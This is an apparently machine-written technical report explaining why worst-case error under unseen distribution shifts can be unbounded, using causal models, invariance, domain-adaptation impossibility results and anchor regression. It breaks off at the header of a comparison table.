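# Why worst-case error under unseen distribution shifts can stay arbitrarily high even for large trained models

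## Background: distribution shift, interventions and worst-case error

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and that of the data it is used on. It happens, for example, when a hospital replaces its scanners or a bank uses a credit-scoring model in a country where it has never lent. Error usually rises after such a change, sometimes slightly and sometimes disastrously, so anyone deciding whether to rely on the model would want an upper limit on it. Whether such a limit exists depends on what the training data contained. This section uses a picture of a cow and three short equations to introduce the terms from statistics and causal inference needed to explain why.

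### What a held-out score covers

Most models today come out of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), a principle that Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out in general form. Inputs x arrive from a distribution P(x), and something Vapnik calls a supervisor attaches an outcome y to each input according to P(y | x). Nobody knows either distribution, and both stay fixed. A loss L(y, f(x)) measures how wrong the prediction f(x) is. For a quantity it is often the squared error; for a classification it can simply be 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. The aim is to find the function f with the lowest expected loss, R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))]. Since P is unknown, nobody can compute R, and ERM minimises the average over the n training examples in its place:

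(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Vapnik gives conditions under which this substitution works. With high probability, the true error rate in yes-or-no classification exceeds the training error rate by at most a margin that shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the flexibility of the set of functions.

In practice, developers test the trained model on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that they set aside at random before training. With 10,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error rate under P, at 95% confidence, regardless of the model's internal structure. This bound does not apply to error under any other distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the held-out test as a guarantee about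 aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution.

The textbook chapter *Considering the Environment* illustrates this with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. If the images stay the same but every label flips, a previously perfect classifier is wrong every time. The earlier data would have been the same whether or not the flip was coming, so robust learning is impossible without some assumption that links the two distributions.

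Milder versions of this problem occur in ordinary practice. D'Amour and colleagues trained production-grade systems for images, text and medical records several times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models had equivalent held-out scores but diverged on stress tests, which measure behaviour the held-out test does not cover. A held-out score may therefore not determine how a model behaves on other data.

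### The cow on the beach

The standard example of the problem comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). Given a photograph of a cow on an alpine pasture, a commercial image tagger returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

Beery and colleagues followed that anecdote with an experiment. They took wildlife photographs from 20 fixed cameras in the American Southwest, trained a network on images from ten of the locations, and tested it at those locations and at nine others. It misclassified 19.06% of images at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each photograph to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error was still more than twice as high at the new locations, so scenery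 outside the crop cannot be the whole explanation. The network dates from the 2010s, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that current models may still rely on the background when evidence of the object itself is missing or ambiguous.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a thought experiment in which a classifier must tell cows from camels. In photographs from one country, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture; in photographs from a second country, 90% do. Most camels stand on sand, so a classifier that answers "cow" whenever the picture is green will do rather well in both countries. Each country is an *environment*, a set of conditions under which someone collects data, with its own distribution. Greenness is a *spurious feature*, an input that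 predicts the outcome in training through a relation that can change elsewhere. The difference between 80% and 90% suggests that this relation is not fixed, but ERM pools the examples from both countries, and the usual random shuffle discards the information about which country each example came from.

Researchers classify distribution shifts by what changes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses *covariate shift* for a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), that leaves P(Y | X) the same, and *concept shift* for a change in P(Y | X). The same change can be either, depending on which inputs the classifier uses. Suppose cows appear in a larger share of beach photographs than before. For a classifier that uses the full image, this is covariate shift, because the relation between image and label still holds and only the mix of images is new. For one that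 uses only the background colour, it is concept shift, because the probability of "cow" given "sand" has gone up.

### Setting a variable from outside

Why does one relation survive the trip to the beach when the other does not? A *structural causal model* gives a way to answer. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each stating how that variable arises from its direct causes and some random noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use this one:

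X₁ ← noise with variance σ²

Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ is a cause of the outcome Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. The noise terms are independent and have mean zero. Grass corresponds roughly to X₂, since the kind of animal largely determines where it is photographed. The animal's shape corresponds to X₁, at least in the sense that its relation to the label holds up well in new settings.

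An *intervention* changes the equation for one or more variables and leaves the others alone. It may fix a variable at a constant, written do(X₂ = x), or replace it with a fresh random draw. Setting a variable differs from observing it. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe an intensive treatment only to high-risk patients. Treatment is associated with high risk in their records, but an intervention that forces the treatment on everyone removes that association. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) likewise treats the beach photograph as a sample from a distribution with an intervention on the background.

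We intervene on each variable in the three-variable model by replacing its equation with an independent random draw from some new distribution. The table shows which of four conditional distributions stay the same after each intervention.

| Variable set from outside | Y given X₁ | Y given X₂ | Y given X₁ and X₂ | X₂ given Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, the cause | same | changes | same | same |
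| X₂, the effect | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Y, the outcome | changes | changes | changes | same |

Predicting Y from its cause, X₁, still works after any intervention except one on Y itself. Every intervention disrupts prediction from the effect, X₂, even an intervention on X₁, because that changes how common each value of Y is and therefore what a given X₂ implies about Y. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, state the general rule that the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variables other than the outcome. A predictor that relies only on relations that are the same in every environment is called an *invariant predictor*. In this example, the invariant predictor is "predict Y = X₁".

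ERM does not choose that rule. Let the training data come in equal parts from two environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' example. Least squares on the pooled data then gives the prediction

(1/16) X₁ + (15/16) X₂

with a mean squared error of 0.94 on the training distribution. The invariant rule has an error of 15 there. By the standard of average training loss ERM is quite right to put nearly all the weight on the effect, which is a far more precise indicator of Y than the cause is, as long as nobody touches it.

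Now suppose an intervention sets X₂ to a constant x. The invariant rule's error stays at 15, but the ERM rule's error becomes 28.2 + (15x/16)². At x = 0, the most typical value of X₂, that is already thirty times the training error. At x = 100, it is about 8,800.

The *support* of the training data is the range of input values that occur in it, and its *coverage* is the set of possible interventions whose effects appear in it. Setting X₂ to zero is well inside the support but outside the coverage. The model has seen many values near zero, but the training environments differed only in σ², and no one ever set X₂ from outside. The beach cow is outside both if the training set has no cows on sand. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) treats interventions that extend the support separately, because even knowing the true causal function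 on the training inputs does not determine its values on the new ones.

Relying on the cause is no longer safe when there is a *confounder*, an unobserved variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome. For example, if the doctors' records omit the patient's risk level, the intensive treatment looks harmful because the sickest patients get it and also recover least often. In the cow example, the region could be a confounder, since a wet country has both green land and cattle.

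We can see the effect in the equations if we drop X₂ and add a hidden variable H with mean zero and variance 1. Let X₁ be H plus noise, and Y be X₁ + H plus noise, with both noises of variance 1. In the training data, Y rises by 1.5 on average for each unit of X₁, because a high X₁ usually comes with a high H. If someone sets X₁ from outside, H no longer moves with it, so Y rises by only 1 on average. A model with slope 1.5 then has an expected squared error of 2 + x²/4 when X₁ is set to x. As Christiansen and colleagues explain, the intervention doesn't change the distribution of Y given both X and H, but it can change the distribution of Y given X, and the model's only input is X.

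### Worst-case error, and the claim about it

For a predictor f and an environment e, write Rᵉ(f) for the expected loss in that environment. The *worst-case error* over a set 𝓕 of possible test distributions is the largest of these:

R_worst(f) = max Rᵉ(f), over all e in 𝓕

(If no largest value exists, the worst-case error is the supremum.) Average error can hide a high error in a rare setting. Suppose a cow detector errs on 1% of pasture photographs and 90% of beach photographs, and that 95% of all photographs show pasture and the rest show beaches. Its average error is about 5.5%, but its worst-case error over the two settings is 90%, which is the relevant figure for a farmer on the coast.

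The set 𝓕 is normally much larger than the set of training environments. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of a model trained on data from 10 countries that has to work in all the others. Researchers have to choose what 𝓕 includes, and a claim of robustness means little until they do. Bühlmann restricts 𝓕 to changes that neither act directly on the outcome nor alter the mechanism that produces it from the inputs. If these changes can be arbitrarily strong, the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error of any linear predictor. In the three-variable model, Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change to the equations for X₁ and X₂, and let the noise variance of Y change up to a fixed maximum. Only the rule "predict Y = X₁" then has a finite worst-case error, which equals that maximum.

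"Arbitrarily high" means slightly different things for different losses. With squared error, it means that the error has no finite upper bound across the distributions in 𝓕. The term (15x/16)² makes the error unbounded in this way when 𝓕 allows every x. With a bounded loss, it means that the error can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, the worst value the loss allows, which is 100% for classification error. The green-means-cow classifier has 100% error in a country where every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass.

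This report examines the claim that if the training data shows the effects of only some possible interventions, the data alone places no limit on the error under the others beyond any limit built into the loss, and neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model provides one. This is because many causal models can produce exactly the same training distributions yet predict different effects for an intervention absent from the training data. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) makes this point about flexible generative networks and adds that the same ambiguity affects learners of any design.

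This claim is about guarantees, not a prediction that every large model will fail on every unfamiliar input. A model may respond correctly to an intervention it has never seen because its architecture happens to favour shape over colour, or because the actual world, among those consistent with the data, is one where the model's predictions remain accurate. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the best of 15 large vision-language models correctly answered 37.1% of questions built around 124 types of spurious correlation. The benchmark draws on mistakes by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, so it was bound to be hard for similar systems. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, which suggests that learning to ignore some shortcuts can help a model ignore new ones. Both figures are averages over selected questions, so neither limits the error on a correlation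 that the benchmark leaves out.

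## Stating which shifts a guarantee has to cover

A claim of robustness should name the set 𝓕 of possible test distributions it covers, because no model is robust to every shift. The flipped cat and dog labels showed this. A predictor that errs on a share r of the inputs before such a flip errs on 1 − r of them after it, so its worst-case error over the two distributions is at least 50%, the error rate of a coin toss. Unlabelled inputs from after the flip do not help, because the flip changes only the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contains a similar result for test inputs outside the training support.

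### Similar inputs are not enough

A developer might reply that nobody expects all labels to flip, and that the new inputs look much like the old ones. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined whether such a reply can support a guarantee. Their learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and also unlabelled examples from the test distribution, which is more than most models get before deployment. They considered three assumptions:

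- The relation of label to input stays the same (covariate shift).
- The two distributions of inputs are close. The distance d is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any region on which two classifiers from a chosen class disagree.
- Some single classifier in that class has low error on both distributions. The lowest achievable sum of its two errors is λ.

The last two assumptions work together. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives the standard bound, here without the term for finite samples:

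test error ≤ training error + d/2 + λ

Ben-David and colleagues proved that a guarantee requires both d and λ to be small. Even under covariate shift, having only one of them small does not guarantee low test error for any learning algorithm that has no labelled examples from the test distribution.

One of their examples shows how the first combination fails. In it, 2,000 points in a row alternate between the test set and the training set, starting with the test set. All test points have label 1 and all training points have label 0. The classifiers are thresholds, which answer 1 to the left of a cut-off and 0 to the right. Covariate shift holds because no point has two different labels. The test and training inputs are also distributed very similarly, since their shares in any interval differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a threshold that is right on every training point is wrong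 on at least 999 of the 1,000 test points. The problem shows up in λ, which is 0.999.

The same thing could happen with photographs. Hardly any image occurs twice, so data almost never contradicts the assumption that labels depend on images in the same way everywhere. Unlabelled data cannot show that λ is small, because λ depends on labels from the test distribution. An argument based on the similarity of the inputs therefore also needs a reason to believe that one classifier can work well on both distributions.

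A common remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. Ben-David and colleagues found pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where this reweighting greatly reduces the error in one and greatly increases it in the other. Stronger assumptions can make learning possible, but it may still require many examples. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when a small class contains a perfect classifier for the test task. Most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the test distribution, but someone still has to collect them.

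### Any training size, some bad split

The difficulty remains even if labels are noise-free and never change. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a countably infinite set of inputs and a list of candidate rules for labeling each input yes or no, one of which is true. The learner sees the true labels on a finite training region and then has to label every input correctly. They prove that for any list of more than two rules and any training size M, there is a region of M inputs from which no learner can recover the true rule in every case.

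The proof starts with any three rules from the list. On any input, at least two of them agree, because there are only two possible answers. There are infinitely many inputs but only three pairs of rules, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training region consists of M of those inputs, the training data is the same whichever rule of the pair is true, so the learner returns the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one.

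Fixing the order in which inputs enter the training data makes guarantees possible. For a finite list of rules, training up to some finite stage of that order is always enough. In results on length generalization, for example, the model trains on all strings up to some length and has to handle longer ones. Yang and colleagues stress that such a bound applies only to length. For the same class of models, the training size needed when inputs are ordered by recursion depth or planning horizon may be arbitrarily larger.

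Yang and colleagues also consider a less demanding standard than perfect recovery, in which a small error is acceptable. If every input has some chance of occurring at test time, there is still a positive error level such that, for any training size, some order gives an error at least that high. That level can be low, because the argument above gives an error of at least half the probability of the inputs on which the two rules differ, and those inputs may be rare. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every split, but it does not imply that errors will be large.

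### Four kinds of set

Researchers use several kinds of 𝓕, and the same model can look safe under one and useless under another. In the cows and camels example, suppose that 80% of the animals in the first country and 90% in the second stand on their usual background, pasture for cows and sand for camels. Each country supplies half of the photographs, and half of each country's photographs show cows. The rule "green means cow" then has an error of 20% in the first country, 10% in the second and 15% on the pooled data. A second classifier, included for comparison, uses only the animal's shape and makes no mistakes in training.

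| Set of test distributions | Worst-case error, "green means cow" | Worst-case error, shape classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.05 around the pooled data | 20% | 5% |
| Ball of radius 0.85 around the pooled data | 100% | 85% |
| Mixtures of the two countries | 20% | 0% |
| Extrapolations with weights down to −1 | 30% | 0% |
| Extrapolations with weights down to −8 | 100% | 0% |
| All interventions on the background | 100% | 0% |

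A *ball* contains every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution. The table uses total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. A ball of radius 0.05 covers every shift up to that size, including a few wrong labels, but it leaves out the country where all cows stand on sand and all camels on grass, which is at distance 0.85. Because the radius limits only the size of a shift, not its kind, a ball large enough to include that country also includes distributions where cow-shaped animals are labeled "camel", and even the shape classifier fails on those.

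Christiansen and colleagues note that some divergences allow only distributions with the same support as the training data, while the Wasserstein distance also allows inputs outside that support. With a single training environment, a common choice is to let the input distribution vary within a ball and hold P(Y | X) fixed, which rules out concept shift by assumption.

*Mixtures* combine the training environments in any proportions. They cover any kind of shift that occurs between those environments, including concept shift, and do not require a causal model. But the error on a mixture is a weighted average of the errors in the environments, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. A guarantee over mixtures therefore does not cover a third country where the link between animal and background is weaker than in either of the first two.

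*Affine extrapolations* go further in the same directions. The weights still add up to 1, but some may be negative. With weights 2 and −1, the errors of 20% and 10% give 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, the error in a country where 70% of animals stand on their usual background. Weights 9 and −8 give the error in a country where none do. Beyond that point some probabilities would be negative, so the extrapolated "distribution" no longer describes any possible country. Extrapolation also cannot cover shifts in directions in which the training environments do not differ. If both countries supplied only daytime photographs, no choice of weights gives a distribution that includes photographs taken at night.

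*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, by Krueger and colleagues, is based on this set. The version of their method that worked best in practice penalizes the variance of the errors across training environments. They tested it on handwritten digits, coloured so that green digits belonged to one class 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Test accuracy was 17.1% for ERM, 22.3% for training against the worst mixture, and 68.7% for risk extrapolation. The optimum was 75%.

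That comparison includes results tuned on the test environment, so it probably makes the method look better than it is. On four benchmarks where settings were chosen using only the training environments, risk extrapolation and ERM were within one percentage point of each other. The method also has a known weakness when one environment is noisier than the others, because equal errors are then the wrong goal and the penalty can push the model towards predicting equally badly everywhere.

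The last set consists of the distributions produced by *interventions* in a causal model. These can be arbitrarily far from the training data, but the set can still exclude distributions in which cows turn into camels, because it limits which mechanisms may change. For the same reason, interventions on the inputs do not cover a change in the outcome's own mechanism, such as annotators adopting a new definition of "cow". Defining the set also requires a causal model, which the training data may not determine.

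### When the causal function is the safest choice

When the shifts to cover are a set of interventions, we can derive which predictor has the lowest worst-case error. Christiansen and colleagues write the outcome as Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the *causal function*, the true dependence of Y on its causes among the inputs, and ξ is everything else that affects Y, including an unobserved confounder H. An intervention on X does not change the distribution of ξ, so the prediction f(X) has the same expected squared error, the variance of ξ, under every such intervention.

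That constant can be higher than the error of other predictors. In the earlier confounder example, X = H + noise and Y = X + H + noise, where H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal rule "predict X" has an error of 2, while the ERM rule, with its slope of 1.5, has an error of 1.5 on the training distribution.

Christiansen and colleagues give two conditions under which the causal function is nevertheless the best choice. One is that 𝓕 contains at least one intervention that makes X independent of the confounder. Under that intervention, X carries no information about ξ, so the error of any other function g is the variance of ξ plus the average of (f(X) − g(X))², and no function can have a lower error than the causal one. In the example, replacing X by an independent random draw with variance 4 leaves the causal rule's error at 2 and raises the ERM rule's error to 3.

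The second condition applies to linear predictors and leaves the link between X and the confounder in place. If the interventions can make X vary without limit in every direction, for example by adding a constant c of any size, the causal function is the only linear predictor with the lowest worst-case error. The variation must cover every direction because, if only one of several inputs ever shifts, a predictor can still use what the others reveal about the confounder.

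### The cost of naming the wrong set

If shifts are limited, a compromise between ERM and the causal rule has a lower worst-case error than either. In the example, if a developer expects X to shift by at most 1 in either direction, the slope with the lowest worst-case error is 4/3. The table gives the expected squared error of each rule for shifts of various sizes.

| Rule | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 10 |
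|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, slope 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 26.50 |
| Best for shifts up to 1, slope 4/3 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 12.67 |
| Causal, slope 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Christiansen and colleagues prove in general that if all the interventions that occur belong to the set the developer named, the predictor that is optimal for that set has a worst-case error no higher than the causal function's. If some fall outside the set, that predictor can do worse than the causal function, and in the linear case its error can grow without limit. In the example, the compromise does better than the causal function for shifts up to 2 and worse for larger ones.

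It is therefore safer to name too large a set of shifts than too small a one, although this sacrifices some accuracy when no shift occurs. A developer who uses the causal rule and never sees a shift gets an error of 2.00 when 1.50 was achievable. Which mistake is worse depends on the application, and anyone claiming robustness should state the largest shift the claim allows for.

Having no limits at all on the interventions creates a different problem, which Christiansen and colleagues demonstrate with a family of models that differ only in a number σ > 0. Slightly simplified, the equations are:

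H ← σ · ε_H

X ← ε_X + H/σ

Y ← βX + ε_Y + H/σ

The ε terms are independent noise variables with mean 0 and variance 1. In the training data, H has an effect only through H/σ, which equals ε_H for any σ, so the distribution of X and Y is exactly the same for all values of σ. Causal models that agree on the training distributions in this way are called *compatible models*.

Now let an intervention set X directly from the hidden variable, X ← iH, where i is a positive constant. A hospital might do this by starting to set doses from a raw risk score that affected earlier treatment only in a rescaled form. X is now iσ · ε_H, and a predictor with slope b has the expected squared error

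(1 + (β − b)iσ)² + 1

When b = β, the error is 2 regardless of σ. For any other slope, the error exceeds any given limit if σ is large enough. With β = 1, i = 1 and the ERM slope of 1.5, the error is 1 if σ = 2, 17 if σ = 10 and 2,402 if σ = 100. No amount of training data provides evidence for one of these values of σ over another.

The causal rule is the only linear rule whose error is bounded across all compatible models, but it is not optimal in any of them. The best slope for a given σ and i is β + 1/(iσ), which reduces the error to 1. Since that slope depends on σ, no single predictor comes close to the optimum in every compatible model. This is true even if β is known, as in the full version of the example, where β can be identified from the data using an observed variable that affects Y only through X.

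The intervention in this example is unusual because it opens a new channel from the confounder H to X. Christiansen and colleagues show that a guarantee is possible again if 𝓕 excludes such cases. Either at least one intervention must cut the link between X and H, or all of them must let H enter X in the same way as before. In both cases, the inputs must also stay within the training support, and the training data must determine the causal function there.

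### Is the worst case the right target?

Critics object that worst-case targets sacrifice too much accuracy to guard against events that may never happen. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues argue in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that a predictor should instead perform well with high probability. They assume that training and test environments are drawn from the same distribution over environments. A predictor's error then varies randomly across environments, and its *quantile risk* at level α is the lowest value that the error stays at or below with probability at least α. Setting α = 1 gives the worst case, apart from environments with probability zero, and α = 0.5 gives the median.

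The choice of α can change which model is better. Suppose one cow detector has an error of 5% in 95 out of 100 regions and 90% in the other five, while a second has an error of 15% everywhere. The first is better at α = 0.9, with 5% against 15%, but the second is better at α = 0.99, with 15% against 90%.

Eastwood and colleagues estimate the distribution of errors from the training environments and smooth it so that it extends beyond the highest error observed. They prove that the estimate approaches the true quantile as environments and examples accumulate, but a tight bound requires many environments. The main assumption, that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, is harder to check. An intervention absent from the training environments may be rare in that distribution or may lie outside it. If it lies outside, the quantile guarantee does not apply,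 however close α is to 1.

*Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) restricts the set differently, to distributions that are sufficiently spread out over a known domain of inputs, and considers the highest average error over them. A distribution qualifies if its entropy is at most γ below that of the uniform distribution. One that is uniform over a fraction p of the domain therefore qualifies if p is at least e^(−γ). With γ = 0.5, the test distribution can fill only 61% of the domain, and the developer does not have to know which part.

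For this target, Loukas and colleagues prove that uniform training data is the best choice if the classifier reaches the same error on whatever distribution it trains on. If the error under the uniform distribution is 1%, their simplified formula limits the error under any qualifying distribution to about 11% for γ = 0.02 and 26% for γ = 0.5. At γ = 4.6 there is no guarantee, because a test distribution may then cover as little as 1% of the domain, possibly exactly the 1% that the classifier gets wrong.

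This is a serious limitation for images, where a realistic shift often moves the data into a very small part of the domain. Photographs of cows on beaches are a tiny fraction of all possible photographs, so a set of diverse distributions would normally exclude a distribution made up only of them. Loukas and colleagues also assume a single fixed labelling function, which excludes concept shift, including the kind that occurs when an intervention on X breaks its link to a confounder.

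## Calculating the worst case when training covers only some interventions

The error after an intervention depends on the causal model behind the data, and the training data usually leaves several compatible models, like those that differed only in σ. Only models that the developer considers possible count. A guarantee has to hold in all of them, because nothing in the data shows which one is true. The worst case therefore runs over compatible models as well as over interventions:

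R_comp(f) = max R(f; M, i), over all compatible models M and all interventions i in the stated set

Here R(f; M, i) is the expected loss of the predictor f after intervention i in model M. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) calls R_comp the worst-case robust risk. No learning algorithm can guarantee a worst-case risk below the lowest value of R_comp over all predictors, because every compatible model produces the same training distributions and the algorithm therefore can't choose a different predictor for each model.

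This definition assumes unlimited data from each training environment, because it starts from the distributions themselves rather than from a sample. More examples from those environments make the estimates of the distributions more precise, but they don't rule out any of the compatible models. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) likewise notes that a larger sample from the training environments does not remove this uncertainty.

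Some of a predictor's error may come from noise that no predictor could avoid. Christiansen and colleagues therefore use the *excess error*, which is a predictor's worst-case error in a model minus the lowest worst-case error any predictor could reach in that model. They call generalization possible if, for any tolerance, some single predictor keeps the excess error within that tolerance in every compatible model. Their results below assume, as in the previous section, that at least one intervention cuts the link between the inputs and the confounder, or that all of them leave it unchanged.

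### Inputs outside the training support

Generalization inside the support is then possible if the training data identifies the causal function there. This condition is demanding. For example, with a single input, linear relations, Gaussian noise and a hidden confounder, many causal slopes fit the same data. Developers need something extra to identify the right one, such as an *instrument*, an observed variable that affects the outcome only through the inputs.

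Even a fully identified causal function does not guarantee low error outside the support of the training data. Suppose the true function could be any continuous function, and some intervention moves inputs into a region that the training data never reached. Then for any predictor and any number c, some model compatible with the training data makes the predictor's excess error at least c.

The proof constructs such a model. Let f be the true causal function, V the variance of everything else that affects the outcome, and f̄ the predictor under examination. Choose a region B outside the support that some intervention reaches with probability p. Now define a new function that equals f on the support and f̄ + h on B, and join the two pieces continuously in the gap between them. Replacing f by this function changes nothing in the training data, because no training input ever falls where the two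 differ. After the intervention, however, the predictor is too low by h, apart from noise, whenever the input falls in B. Its error is then at least

p h² − 2h √(pV)

while the new causal function has an error of only V. With p = 0.1 and V = 1, setting h to 35.1 already gives an excess error of 100, and a larger h gives any number one likes. A classifier's loss cannot grow like this, but the same construction can make all of its answers in B wrong.

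The construction works for every f̄, including a very large network that reproduces f perfectly on the support. The true function does not have to be smooth in B, even if the network's architecture makes its own output there smooth and plausible. Ruling out bad compatible models requires an assumption about the process that generates the data.

This problem also arises when the inputs can in principle take any value. Christiansen and colleagues note that a finite dataset always lies within some bounded region, so predicting accurately beyond it requires assumptions about the function.

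One sufficient assumption is that the causal function belongs to a class in which the values on the support determine the values everywhere else. Straight lines have this property, and so do quadratic polynomials if the support contains at least three points. Generalization is then possible even to test distributions arbitrarily far from the training distribution, but the predictions can depend heavily on the class chosen. Suppose the training inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1, and the data identifies the causal function there as x². The quadratic x² and a function that follows x² up to x = 1, then continues as a straight line with slope 2, both fit the training data perfectly, but at x = 4 the first equals 16 and the second equals 1 + 2 × 3 = 7.

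Christiansen and colleagues build a method, NILE, on the straight-line assumption. It uses an instrument to fit a flexible curve within the training range and then extends the curve linearly. They present linear extension as a reasonable default when no background knowledge is available, but it does not guarantee that the extended curve is correct.

### What a limit on the slope gives

A weaker assumption is that the causal function never rises or falls by more than K per unit of input. In the example, let K = 2. The function has the value 1 at x = 1, so at x = 4 it must lie between −5 and 7. A predictor that also respects the slope limit lies in the same range, so it can be wrong by at most 12, or 144 in squared error. In general, let δ be the largest distance from any test input to the nearest point of the support. If every intervention removes the confounding, the excess error is at most

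4δ²K²

for any predictor that equals the causal function on the support and obeys the same slope limit. With δ = 3 and K = 2 this gives the 144 of the example.

A predictor can improve on that figure by staying at about 1 beyond the training range, in the middle of the possible values. It is then wrong by at most about 6, or 36 in squared error. This squared error is a quarter of the general bound, but it still grows with the square of the distance.

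The bounds are weaker if some interventions leave confounding in place. The table shows Christiansen and colleagues' three bounds, with V = 1 in the numerical column.

| Interventions in the set | Bound on the excess error | Value for δ = 3, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All remove the confounding | 4δ²K² | 144 |
| At least one removes it | 4δ²K² + 4δK√V | 168 |
| All leave it as it was | 12δ²K² + 32δK√V | 624 |

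If a predictor is optimal in one of the compatible models, the last row bounds its excess error in the others. All three bounds are upper limits, so the actual excess error may be much lower.

The developer has to get K from somewhere other than the training data. The steepness of a fitted curve within the support gives only a lower limit on K. For some physical systems, an engineer may know how fast a quantity can respond and can use that to set K. For photographs, it is unclear how to define the distance between a pasture and a beach, let alone how quickly the correct label can change over that distance.

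### Larger shifts in a direction already seen

Shifts can also be new in strength or direction while the inputs stay within the support. New strength is easier to handle than new direction. The previous section derived a compromise slope of 4/3 for a developer who expected X to shift by at most 1, but the calculation assumed a known causal model. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) shows how to estimate such compromises from data when all relations are linear.

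Their method uses an *anchor*, an observed variable that comes from outside the system and causes some of the differences in the training data. It can be a label for the environment, such as the hospital or the time period. Let r = Y − bX be the residual of a linear predictor and r̄ₑ its mean in environment e. Anchor regression then chooses b to minimise

E[(r − r̄ₑ)²] + γ E[r̄ₑ²]

When γ = 1, the loss is the ordinary squared error, so the method gives the same result as ERM. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that differ systematically between environments. As γ goes to infinity, the method approaches the standard instrumental-variable estimate, which equals the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the outcome only through the inputs and moves them in enough directions.

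In the earlier confounder example, X = H + noise and Y = X + H + noise. Suppose training covers two equally common environments, one that shifts X up by 0.5 and one that shifts it down by 0.5. ERM gives a slope of 1.44. Anchor regression with γ = 4 gives 4/3, the best slope for shifts up to 1, and a very large γ gives nearly 1, the causal slope. In general, anchor regression minimises the worst-case error over shifts up to √γ times as large as those in training. This protection holds even if the anchor directly influences the outcome or the confounder, although the data then no longer identifies the causal coefficients.

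Later methods vary this idea. DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients) also uses changes in the variance of the inputs. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) describes it as penalising excess risk across environments, whereas anchor regression penalises the part of the residual that the anchor explains. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) defines a set of plausible perturbations of two training environments, again with a parameter γ for their strength, and minimises the worst-case error over that set. These methods extrapolate from differences between the training environments, so they need the inputs to have shifted in the relevant direction in at least one environment.

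### A dose that no hospital set independently

The simplest case of a missing direction has two inputs, only one of which the training environments shift. Let X₁ be a patient's age, X₂ the dose of a drug and Y a symptom score, all measured as deviations from an average in suitable units. The training data comes from several hospitals whose patients differ in average age. In all of them, doctors set the dose entirely by the severity of the illness, N₂, which the records omit. The equations are:

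X₁ ← age shift of the hospital + N₁

X₂ ← N₂

Y ← b₁X₁ + tX₂ + (0.8 − t)N₂ + N_Y

The N terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number t is the effect of the drug itself, and 0.8 − t is the effect of severity.

In the training data X₂ equals N₂, so the two terms that contain t add up to 0.8X₂ and the data is the same for every value of t. If t = 0.8, the drug raises the symptom score and severity has no effect of its own. If t = −2, the drug greatly lowers the score, but sicker patients get more of it and still have worse symptoms. In both cases, regression gives a coefficient of 0.8 on the dose and a residual variance of 1.

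Now a new hospital raises every dose by s, whatever the patient's condition. The true score changes by ts and the prediction by 0.8s, so the expected squared error becomes

1 + (0.8 − t)² s²

Suppose medical knowledge limits t to values between −2 and 2, and the dose can shift by up to s = 10. Regression's error is then largest at t = −2, where it is 1 + 2.8² × 100 = 785.

For a predictor with any other coefficient b on the dose, the error is

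1 + (0.8 − b)² + (t − b)² s²

Its worst case over t replaces (t − b)² with (2 + |b|)². For s = 10, the worst-case error is lowest at b = 0, which means ignoring the dose, and it is then 1.64 + 4 × 100 = 401.64. The table compares the rules for shifts of different sizes.

| Largest shift of the dose, s | Regression, b = 0.8 | Ignoring the dose, b = 0 | Best linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
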